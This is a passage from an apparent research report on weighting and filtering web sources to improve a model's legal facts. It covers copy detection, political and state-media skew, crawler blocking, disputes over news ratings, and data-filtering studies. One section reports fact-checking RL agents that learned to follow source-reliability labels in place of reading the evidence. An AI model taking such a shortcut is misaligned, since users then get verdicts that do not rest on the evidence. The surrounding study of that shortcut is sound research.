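A developer can avoid the majority problem by checking a sample of each publisher's claims against the official text. The Google team did something similar in one version of the KBT experiments. Instead of assuming a starting accuracy of 80% for every source, they set the starting accuracies by comparing extracted facts with Freebase, a large database of facts. A measure of how well the method ranked true facts above false ones rose from 0.439 to 0.693. This may overstate the benefit, because Freebase also supplied most of the answers for the test.

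In the flight data studied in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), some values came mostly from groups of sites that copied one another, so several methods rated the copiers as accurate and the sites with the right information as inaccurate. When the researchers supplied accuracy figures from a checked sample, every method did better than a simple majority vote.

For law, software could extract dates, article numbers and legal status from each publisher's pages, then check them in an official register against the version of the law in force when each page appeared. A second score could record how fast a publisher updates its pages. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes such a measure, called freshness, for facts that change.

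Small publishers provide few claims to check, so their accuracy is hard to estimate. If 45 of a publisher's 50 sampled claims are right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 79% and 96%. A blog with five correct claims out of five could have a true accuracy as low as 57%. A developer who is cautious about small samples would give the blog less weight than it deserves, but that weight would still be based on better evidence than how well known the blog is.

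The newspaper's misreading would count only slightly against it. If the newspaper got 190 of 200 checked claims right, one more error lowers its accuracy from 95% to 94.5%. The mistaken article would keep almost its full weight unless the developer also checked that article and weighted it separately.

### When sources copy one another

Suppose three blogs, each right 70% of the time, give one date for a rule, and an official register that is right 90% of the time gives another. One of the two dates is correct, and nothing favors either in advance. Each blog contributes odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. If the blogs made their checks independently, their odds multiply:

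2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 12.7

When a register that is right 90% of the time disagrees with three blogs that are each right 70% of the time, the register contributes odds of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1. If the blogs are independent, their joint odds are (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so they outweigh the register. If all three copied one post, they count as a single piece of evidence with odds of 2.33 to 1, and the register outweighs them.

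*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) handles cases in between by counting only part of a copier's vote, since a copier may have checked some of its facts. If a developer is certain that the blogs copy one another and expects copiers to take 80% of their facts from others, the first blog counts as one vote, the second as 0.2 and the third as 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). The votes total 1.24, so the blogs' odds are 2.33 to the power of 1.24, or about 2.9 to 1.

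These odds describe how likely each date is to be true, but training weights change only how much the model trains on each version. The last column of the table gives the register's share of training when each document's weight equals its source's accuracy, adjusted for copying.

| How the blogs count | Odds for the blogs' date | Chance that the register is right | Register's share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
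| As three independent sources | 12.7 to 1 | 41% | 30% |
| As 1.24 sources | 2.9 to 1 | 76% | 51% |
| As one source | 2.3 to 1 | 79% | 56% |

In the last row, the developer has good reason to think the register is right, but the blogs' date still accounts for 44% of the model's exposure. This is because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a date is right, while each document only adds to the date's exposure. A developer who wants the model to be as confident as the evidence justifies would have to work out the odds for each claim before setting the weights to match.

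The register's 90% accuracy figure is also artificial. An official register of laws holds the authoritative text, so it shouldn't be treated as just another source. It can still contain a typing error or an old version, but six independent blogs agreeing on another date should not outweigh it. Under the formula, they would, even if the register were right 99% of the time.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested their method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often listed different authors for the same book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

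| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting stores by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copied listings | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

Discounting copies helped more than weighting sources by accuracy. The stores that others copied most were unreliable, and a vote among ten of them was right about only 58% of the books. A widely copied legal briefing may therefore deserve no extra trust.

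The method detects copying through shared mistakes. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and one may copy 80% of its facts from the other. With ten possible wrong answers, they are about 40 times as likely to share a mistake if one copies the other as if they work independently. With only one plausible wrong answer, they are about four times as likely. Many legal errors, such as an outdated deadline, are of the second kind, so sharing one is weaker evidence of copying.

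Copying can also be indirect. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* distinguishes sites that all copy one source from chains in which each site copies the last, and both could plausibly occur among client notes. The KBT team considered copy detection across billions of web sources an open problem in 2015. A simpler safeguard for law would be to group notes that share unusual wording or link to the same briefing, and give each group one vote.

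### How models weigh sources in a prompt

Trained models already favor some sources over others when documents in a prompt conflict. The 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested mostly preferred institutions to individuals, until a less credible source repeated its claim. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, although the KBT results suggest that popularity is a poor guide to accuracy.

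Models don't always favor the sources they rate as more credible. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, across 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139 combinations, the stated preference was the same as the one the model had shown with conflicting tables, but stronger. In 38, it was the opposite.

Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by fine-tuning a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. The fine-tuning, together with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference between sources.

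Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined whether models ignore bad sources when told to. They invented agencies, crimes and disasters, then had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy texts. The models had three tasks:

- With only an unreliable document to go on, they should decline to answer.
- With a reliable and an unreliable document that disagreed, they should follow the reliable one.
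- When summarizing both kinds of document, they should leave out facts that only the unreliable one contained.

The table gives error rates for the anonymous texts, with Britannica as the reliable source in the second and third tasks.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | 96.2% | 99.3% | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| Choose between sources | 32.5% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
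| Summarize selectively | 40.2% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 42.2% |

When Britannica and an anonymous text disagreed, OpenAI's o3 almost always followed Britannica, but it repeated the anonymous text every time it had no better source. A model that searches for an obscure provision and finds only one bad blog post is in the same position. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

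The models did worse on real news. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with articles on the same subject from unreliable outlets and inserted a small contradiction, such as the color of someone's shirt. Gemini's error rate rose to 24.0%, from an average of 9.3% on the invented documents. It often declined to answer, even though it could explain that Reuters was the more trustworthy source. The choice may have been harder because the real articles were more alike in style, and notes from two law firms would be even more alike.

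Asking a model to judge its sources' reliability before it answers may not help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a small trial in which a model assessed how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

All of these experiments put the sources in the prompt, so they show how already trained models use documents they are given. They don't show what a model would learn from pretraining on the same documents.

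### When a label replaces the check

Reliability labels can change a model's conclusion even when the evidence stays the same. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested models that judge whether evidence supports a claim. Each piece of evidence had a label for its source's reliability. The researchers swapped the "high" and "low" labels and changed nothing else.

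They argue that a label should affect how confident a model is and whether it requests more evidence, while the verdict should depend on the content of the evidence. The models' confidence and requests for evidence nearly always changed as intended. But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts in Qwen3 models, and up to 50% in Veri-R1, a fact-checking model trained by other researchers.

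Most of the changed verdicts in the main test switched to or from "not enough information", which can be a sensible response to a weak source. Between 13% and 40% were complete reversals. In one case, raising the label on a Facebook post from low to high, without changing the post's wording, turned "supports" into "refutes", with 95% confidence both times. The second verdict happened to be right.

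Instructing the models to base their verdicts on the evidence made the problem worse in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the models declined to decide more often. Training on fact-checking also made it worse in the larger Qwen model, although labels were not part of the reward. Every claim with a low-trust source in the training examples was false, so the model could rely on the label instead of reading the evidence. Su and colleagues then trained on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. This reduced the changes in four of six settings for the smaller model but had no detectable effect on the larger one.

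A model can also identify a publisher from its writing. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of "fake" and "real" news, which also supplied the real articles for the SMeL Test. All the real articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The reported accuracy of classifiers trained on this collection is often above 99%.

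Verma found that a classifier could get a perfect score from the subject field alone, because the two groups of articles use different subject names. Removing that field, the Reuters name and duplicate articles only lowered the score from 0.994 to 0.981, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the 1,000 most predictive words, the score was still 0.926. The classifier had learned to distinguish a news agency's house style from web publishing.

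On short political statements from a different collection, Verma's classifiers ranked false statements above true ones only 54% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A larger language model also performed poorly. A developer who trains a classifier on publisher ratings to score unrated legal pages could easily end up with one that similarly detects house style rather than accuracy.

Two precautions can reduce this risk. Chandra and colleagues tested their scoring model only on publishers that were absent from its training data. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), which builds publisher scores from ratings of single articles, checked whether the rating model, Llama 3.3, could recognize the publisher. Given articles published after its release, the model correctly named none of the 60 sites they came from. Neither precaution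 shows that the ratings are accurate, but the second makes it less likely that the model is rating the publisher's name instead of the article.

### No direct test in pretraining

No published pretraining run seems to have weighted sources by factual reliability and then measured the accuracy of the model's answers. Of the closest projects, *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* scores whole hosts, but by how useful a classifier predicts their pages will be for pretraining rather than by factual reliability. *PretrainRL* (2026) tries to make likely falsehoods less probable during pretraining, but it works on individual claims and does not weight sources.

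Yandex's work on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* comes closest to addressing this question, because its developers set out to improve factual knowledge. They searched for web pages that helped answer factual test questions, then traced those pages through their own data. Only 35% were in the final training set. Filters had removed 24%, and the other 41% had never been collected.

The developers responded by building a separate selection of fact-rich pages, using classifiers that copied a large model's labels. Scores on factual tests improved when they added the pages that the best classifier rated highly. But a page can be full of facts and get some of them wrong, and the developers don't describe any check on publishers' accuracy. Their factual tests also cover only facts that don't change over time. They rely on search for anything that changes quickly, so their results are little evidence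 about facts such as the start date of an amended rule.

A fairly small experiment could test source weighting directly for law. Researchers could train three models on the same legal pages, weighting the pages equally for the first, by publisher ratings for the second, and by each publisher's accuracy against an official register for the third. They would need to calculate the accuracy scores from one set of provisions and question the models about another, to find out whether a publisher's accuracy on some rules predicts its accuracy on others. They should also include questions that the highest-weighted publishers get wrong, because weighting would make those errors worse.

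## What biases does curation add?

Every document contains more than the one fact a developer wants to get right. A filter or weight that lowers the share of false statements about that fact can therefore also change what a model learns about political arguments, small countries or less common languages.

Developers can check a factual error against an authoritative source. For example, if a model says that the Annex III rules started in August 2026, Article 113 of the EU AI Act shows whether that is right. No source gives the correct mix of subjects, viewpoints or languages, so developers can only measure a skew in that mix against a baseline they choose, such as the same collection before filtering. The unfiltered web isn't neutral, so a departure from it isn't automatically harmful.

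As a made-up example, suppose 100 documents discuss the delay to the high-risk rules, and each also says whether the delay was a good idea.

| Publisher | Documents | Give the wrong date | Oppose the delay | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official bodies | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law firms | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Campaign groups | 40 | 20 | 35 | 18 |

A developer who notices that half of the campaign groups' documents are wrong might drop them all.

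| Documents kept | Number | False share | Share opposing the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 30% | 55% |
| All except campaign groups | 60 | 17% | 33% |
| Only those with the right date | 70 | 0% | 47% |

Dropping the campaign groups nearly halves the false share, but it also cuts opposition to the delay from 55% of the documents to 33%. The last row shows a perfect filter based only on errors, not opinions. Opposition still falls from a majority to a minority, because opponents in the example get the date wrong more often than supporters do.

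### Political content in training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political stances of three open model families with those in their training text. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and the figures here come from its revised version.

They measured each model's stance with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, such as one on free childcare. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negation, and combined these with 12 sets of instructions. Each model answered every combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on a policy issue is its average agreement, from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support.

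For the training text, they sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets. Two language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. A third model then labelled which documents supported or opposed positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. The stance of a dataset on an issue is

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. With 60 documents in favor and 20 against, the stance is 0.5.

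| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with its model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, main pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, end of pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
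| OLMo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The average correlation across seven model-dataset pairs was 0.88. The result for Pythia was not statistically significant, partly because that model gave many invalid answers. The ratios may be too low, because the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles in a news test set but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

A correlation this high still doesn't prove that the text caused the stances. Each figure rests on only eight points, one per issue, so the plausible range for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The datasets are also very alike. The stances in the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If a model's stances have a correlation of 0.88 with its own dataset, its correlation with a second dataset that resembles the first this closely must be at least

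0.88 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.71

A model would therefore seem to agree with text it had never seen. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative rather than causal. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points to another difficulty, which is that a developer's region affects its choice of data, languages and moderation rules all at once.

Waight and colleagues came closer to testing cause because they changed a Llama model's training text. They compared three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. All three made the model's answers more favorable to China's government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random pages answered yes, while the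 one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

The Ceron study also offers some evidence against the common suspicion that quality filtering gives models their political lean. The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated of the four pretraining datasets, lean the same way as the other two on all eight issues and have a higher ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. Curation seems to have mainly affected the strength of some stances, with clear differences between the less and more curated datasets on foreign policy and economic policy.

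This counts against the strongest version of the claim, but smaller effects are still possible. Ceron and colleagues did not compare one crawl before and after filtering, and the four datasets also differ in their sources. A filter could remove most writing on one local dispute without changing an average over eight broad issues. Developers who want to explain a model's lean should also look at later training, since the example answers for OLMo 3 had by far the highest ratio. But later training can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way.

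### Subjects and writers that filters favor

The evidence for skew in subject matter is more direct. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared FineWeb-Edu scores across subjects and found that science pages scored among the highest, and that the usual cut-offs of 3 or 4 clearly over-represented some subjects. This skew is partly intended, since the developers set out to find educational text, but it is a problem for users who ask about subjects the classifier scores poorly.

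Filters can also favor some writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and found that it gave reliable and unreliable news similar scores. They also applied it to articles from US high school newspapers, and it was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was larger or in a wealthier, better educated or more urban area. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* as an example of how developers' values enter technical products.

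That filter is no longer used, but newer ones may work in a similar way. In the rewriting experiment, pages scored higher when an AI model rewrote the same content in an encyclopedic style. People who learned to write that way at school or work have the same advantage without rewriting.

For law, the loss could be greatest at the local level. A small-town newspaper may be the only publication that reports a council's parking rules, and a tenants' group may explain an eviction procedure in plainer and less polished language than a law firm. If a filter drops both, the share of false claims about well-known national laws might fall while the model learns nothing about local laws, and a benchmark on national law would measure only the improvement.

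### Official text and state media

Preferring official text seems the safest rule for legal facts, because a statute's text determines whether a statement about it is true, but it can also teach a model to describe laws only as their makers do. Official bodies publish much more than binding rules. The articles of the Digital Omnibus set the new dates, while its recitals give the lawmakers' reasons for the delay, and the European Parliament's page presents the act as a simplification. Raposo's opinion that the changes were mostly cosmetic comes from commentary, so a model trained almost entirely on official pages could get every date right and still miss such criticism.

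Web addresses are a poor way to separate legal texts from government news and press releases. Kenya's state news agency, for example, publishes under go.ke, the Kenyan government's domain. A developer who gave that domain extra weight would boost the agency's news along with Kenya's statutes. Weighting by document type, so that an article of a law counts for more than a ministry's press release, would separate them better.

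In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much state media is in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public collections of web text. They counted as state media any news outlet that a government owns, operates or heavily influences, so the BBC is included as well as Russia's RT. They used an outside database to separate editorially independent outlets from controlled ones. State media made up less than 1% of English pages, but a much larger share in some languages with little web text.

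| Language | Pages from state media | Part of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |

A developer who removed every controlled outlet would lose about a tenth of the Uyghur pages. That might reduce a government's influence on the model, but it would also remove text the model learns the language from, and perhaps the only reports of some official decisions.

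Blocking known outlets would miss most of the copied material. In the Chinese text that Waight and colleagues searched, only 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated news came from a known government or news site. There were about 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer commercial models complete distinctive state-media phrases much more often than the models in the original study.

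The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models about 37 countries, each home to more than 70% of its language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favorable to the government than answers in English. This result is correlational and concerns tone rather than accuracy.

Combining sources with opposing views doesn't necessarily cancel out their biases. Li, Haider and colleagues gave four older models articles from state media, then asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. For example, Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. When the models could draw on media from every claimant country, their answers were more consistent across languages than when they read only one country's media. But those answers also agreed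 least with Wikipedia, the study's factual standard, so a developer who measured only consistency would have considered the mixture an improvement.

### Reliable sites that close their doors

Some of the skew arises before any filter runs. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay away from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

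Sites that block crawlers could raise the false share before curation begins. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites excluded CCBot, which collects the public Common Crawl archive that many developers use, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. Suppose 700 documents about a claim are right and 300 are wrong, and the crawler can reach 55% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones. It collects 385 right documents and 285 wrong ones, so by the earlier formula for filters, the false share rises from 30% to 42.5%.

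The real effect is probably smaller. Reputable sites publish some errors and misinformation sites some accurate reports. Crawlers can also ignore the file, although Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite evidence that the major AI crawlers generally respect it. Popularity may explain part of the gap between the two groups. According to *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), about 25% of the thousand most popular sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. None of these figures covers law firms, which publish notes to attract clients and may have less reason to block crawlers.

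Blocking also explains why the study of state media found that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Controlled outlets therefore grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while other state media fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
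|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Independent state media almost disappeared, while controlled state media grew only slightly. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers opting out of crawling. They applied 2025 labels to every year, which could have affected the result because the database had just reclassified Voice of America's publisher from independent to controlled. With 2022 labels, the controlled share of state-media pages still rose from 33% to 82%.

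Weighting can't add pages that nobody collected. A developer could license articles from publishers that block crawlers, but this would favor publishers large enough to negotiate a contract and still leave out small specialist sites.

### Who may rate sources?

Publisher ratings would help a developer counter this imbalance, but people disagree about who should produce them. The fiercest dispute is over NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, makes the critics' case. It reports that NewsGuard has offered its data to AI companies since 2023, and that it rates China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, a conservative American channel. The critics' worry is reasonable, because developers who license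 the same scores would copy one company's judgements into many models.

Defenders reply that NewsGuard's criteria mostly concern procedures that anyone can check. The Free Speech Center's *FIRE sues Federal Trade Commission over agency's targeting of news rating service* lists some of them, including whether a site verifies information, corrects errors regularly and discloses its owners. Sites across the political spectrum have objected to low scores, including the left-wing Consortium News, which sued. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2025, ruling in a decision that NewsGuard quotes that the statements at issue were expressions of opinion.

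That ruling protects rating companies, but it should also make developers careful, because an opinion about a publisher can be well founded without measuring how often the publisher misstates the law.

The US government has intervened against NewsGuard, though over advertising rather than AI training. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents on 20 May 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In September 2025, the FTC approved a merger of two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that the combined company use no third-party news ratings. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, which sides with NewsGuard, notes that the condition was not in the first draft and appeared after Newsmax asked for it.

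NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the government should not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression" (NewsGuard, 2026). The FTC had rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that NewsGuard had shown neither an action serious enough to deter speech nor a causal link to its ratings. The agency closed the investigation in April after three other advertising companies agreed not to collude in using such ratings (The Washington Times, 2026). NewsGuard still appealed a court's refusal to block the FTC's actions, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* describes judges questioning its lawyer about the harm it had suffered.

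These measures bind advertisers, so AI developers can still use the ratings. But the measures could affect training data indirectly, by making ratings less profitable to produce or by discouraging raters from giving low scores to outlets with political allies.

Other governments regulate AI developers more directly. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes a checklist for these summaries, which covers whether a provider names its crawlers, gives the collection period and explains how it treats robots.txt and paywalls. These details would help outsiders judge whether blocking has skewed a dataset. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that require companies to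 restrict politically sensitive content. Chinese developers may therefore have to skew their data in ways that European regulators would want to know about.

For legal facts, a developer can avoid part of the argument about bias by checking publishers' claims against an official register instead of buying general ratings. The choice of publishers and laws to check would still affect the result.

### A test that separates repair from bias

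Researchers could measure both effects by training one model on curated text and another on an equal amount of text drawn at random from the original collection, then testing both on questions that have a right answer and questions that don't. The models would differ only in which documents they saw, so repeating the training runs could show whether a gap between them came from the curation or from chance.

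Questions about settled legal facts would measure whether curation corrected the model's errors. One could ask when the Annex III rules start to apply, with the jurisdiction and date stated in the question. Questions about contested policy, such as whether the EU was right to delay those rules, would measure bias. The researchers could ask each of these in several wordings and score the stance of the answers, as the Ceron study did. They would not count any answer as correct, but would record how far the curated model's stance had moved from the uncurated model's.

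| Legal facts | Policy questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Same stance | The curation repaired errors |
| More accurate | Different stance | It repaired errors and added a skew |
| No more accurate | Different stance | It only added a skew |
| More accurate in some languages, less in others | Either | It moved coverage from one group to another |

Correcting facts can legitimately change a model's stance. A model that learns that companies still have an AI literacy duty might reasonably become less critical of the Omnibus for weakening that duty. The policy questions should therefore include some that don't depend on any fact the curation is likely to correct, such as whether governments should regulate AI at all.

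The results also need a breakdown by jurisdiction and language, because overall accuracy can rise while accuracy in one group falls. Suppose a test has 900 questions in English and 100 in Maltese. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80% in English and falls from 50% to 30% in Maltese, the overall score still improves from 68% to 75%. EU law is well suited to this part of the test because the official versions of a regulation set the same dates in every language, so a model that gives different dates in English and Maltese must be wrong in at least one of them.

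An older study shows what an English-only test would miss on the policy questions. In *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models*, Walker and Timoneda (2024) had two OpenAI models complete a sentence about a woman who has an abortion.

| Chance of a liberal response | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 43% | 57% |
| Swedish | 53% | 67% |
| English | 49% | 96% |

The shift in English was more than three times as large as in the other languages, and the gap between Polish and Swedish stayed at about ten points. Walker and Timoneda attribute that gap to the training text, and they attribute the overall shift to OpenAI's later filtering of answers. However, OpenAI had not fully disclosed GPT-4's training data.

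Differences in a model's bias between languages are hard to explain without a controlled comparison. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek was more biased towards Beijing's position on Taiwan in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what the mix of training text would suggest. The paper suggests deliberate training as one possible reason but cannot rule out others. In the proposed test, the researchers would know exactly which training documents the two models shared.

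In a sovereignty dispute, each claimant has laws that treat the territory as its own, so "Which country does Crimea belong to?" has different answers under Russian and Ukrainian law. Researchers could ask the model about each country's law, where they can check the answers, and score separately which claim it endorses when the question names no legal system.

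## Is it better to delete misstatements, keep them or correct them?

Deleting a page because of one wrong date also removes its correct statements, its opinions and perhaps the only account of a local rule. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that models don't need clean text to learn well if they are large enough and train for long enough, which weakens the case for accepting that loss.

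### The case for deleting nothing

Mohri and colleagues took random samples of Common Crawl, the public web archive, and trained models on each sample with and without filtering. They looked for the best result that each version could produce at any computing cost:

L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(D, M, N)

Here ℓ is the prediction loss of a model with M parameters after N training steps on text D. In practice, the models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on the same text many times, until the results levelled off or computing time ran out.

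On the smallest sample, about 670 million tokens, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

| Filter | Text left |
|---|---|
| Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% |
| Pages in English | 28.2% |
| All the rules behind the RefinedWeb dataset | 13% |
| The full DCLM procedure, including its quality classifier | 2.1% |

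The smallest model did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions.

Unfiltered text took longer to beat RefinedWeb when the sample was larger. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample, but about ten through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues project from crossing points like these that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ floating-point operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. They expect filtering to remain important until developers have enough computing power to reach 10³⁰.

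Mohri and colleagues found that a large model (330 million parameters) predicted normal text better when its training data also included web pages with the words in random order. They suggest that a shuffled page still shows which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris". This would help little with an amended law, because a shuffled page about the AI Act would link the high-risk rules to both 2026 and 2027 without showing which date is in force.

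These results mostly measure prediction loss, averaged over two collections of web pages and one of AI-written text. Scores on three easy benchmarks, covering school science and common sense, were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern. Neither measure can show whether a model has learned the correct start date for a rule. A wrong date affects only a few tokens on a page, so a model could learn thousands of wrong dates with almost no change in its average loss.

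### Falsehoods that look like good text

Mohri and colleagues make an exception for "non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data". They expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. Confident misstatements about law fall under the same exception.

Their theory helps explain why misstatements are different from junk. They prove, for a very simple model, that bad text does no harm if the model has enough capacity to process it separately. The proof assumes that the model can tell the kinds of text apart exactly. Shuffled pages are easy to recognize, but two client notes may use the same words until one gives the right date and the other a wrong one.

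In one experiment by Mohri and colleagues, the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage when it had to predict the first token of a page, because nothing had yet shown whether the page was shuffled. They don't expect larger models to solve this, but consider it unimportant because most uses involve more than a few tokens. Short legal questions are a harder case because they often give no clue to the period they concern.

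To measure how common convincing falsehoods are, they searched the crawl for pages that shared keywords with MMLU benchmark questions. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages per question, and the false share is calculated from those averages.

| Subject | Supporting | Refuting | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0% |
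| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 6.0% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 6.5% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 7.6% |

Another 21 to 28 pages per question did neither. Mohri and colleagues conclude that actively harmful pages are relatively rare, though they call this a very brief study.

### Would the counts look the same for law?

None of the four subjects is law, and the method may favor accurate pages. Mohri and colleagues chose subjects such as world religions because questions about them contain very rare keywords. Those keywords probably lead to specialist pages. Questions about the AI Act contain ordinary terms such as "high-risk", which also appear in opinion columns and marketing.

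The bigger difference is that laws change. Suppose a search on 26 July 2026 found 29 pages that gave the AI Act's then-current date for the high-risk rules and two that gave another date. The false share would be 6.5%, the same as for astronomy. The next day, the amended dates took effect, which would have made all 29 pages wrong and raised the false share to at least 94%, even though their text had not changed. The study's crawl ends before 2023, so it could not have included this change.

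Partisan writing can also concentrate errors in a few subjects. In the Chinese web text described earlier, for example, state media text was rare overall but common on pages about political leaders and institutions. So even if the average share of false statements across many subjects is low, the share for a disputed law could be high.

Many legal facts probably do resemble facts in astronomy. Few people have a reason to misreport which city the EU's Court of Justice sits in, and the answer has not changed for decades. Developers could find the provisions that need attention by repeating the count with questions about law, as long as the answer key gives the period when each answer is correct. They should count outdated pages separately from pages that were always wrong, because the two need different corrections.

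### When deletion helps

In an appendix, Mohri and colleagues work out when a filter improves a model's answer. Their simplified model answers a question by giving each training example a weight for its similarity to the question. Let P be the weighted share of examples with the right answer, and let r be the pass rate of wrong examples divided by the pass rate of right ones. The filter reduces the loss on the right answer by

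−log(P + (1 − P)·r)

This is another form of the earlier false-share formula, and it also shows that the size of the effect depends on how many examples were wrong initially.

| Filter | Astronomy (P = 0.935) | High-risk deadline (P = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes every wrong page (r = 0) | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| Passes wrong pages half as often as right ones (r = 0.5) | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Treats both alike (r = 1) | 0 | 0 |
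| Passes wrong pages twice as often (r = 2) | −0.06 | −0.53 |

Filtering helps little in astronomy, where nearly all the relevant pages are correct. For a recently amended rule, it could help a lot or do serious damage, depending on how good the filter is. Very strict filtering is risky even if the filter is fairly accurate, because it may remove every correct page about an obscure provision.

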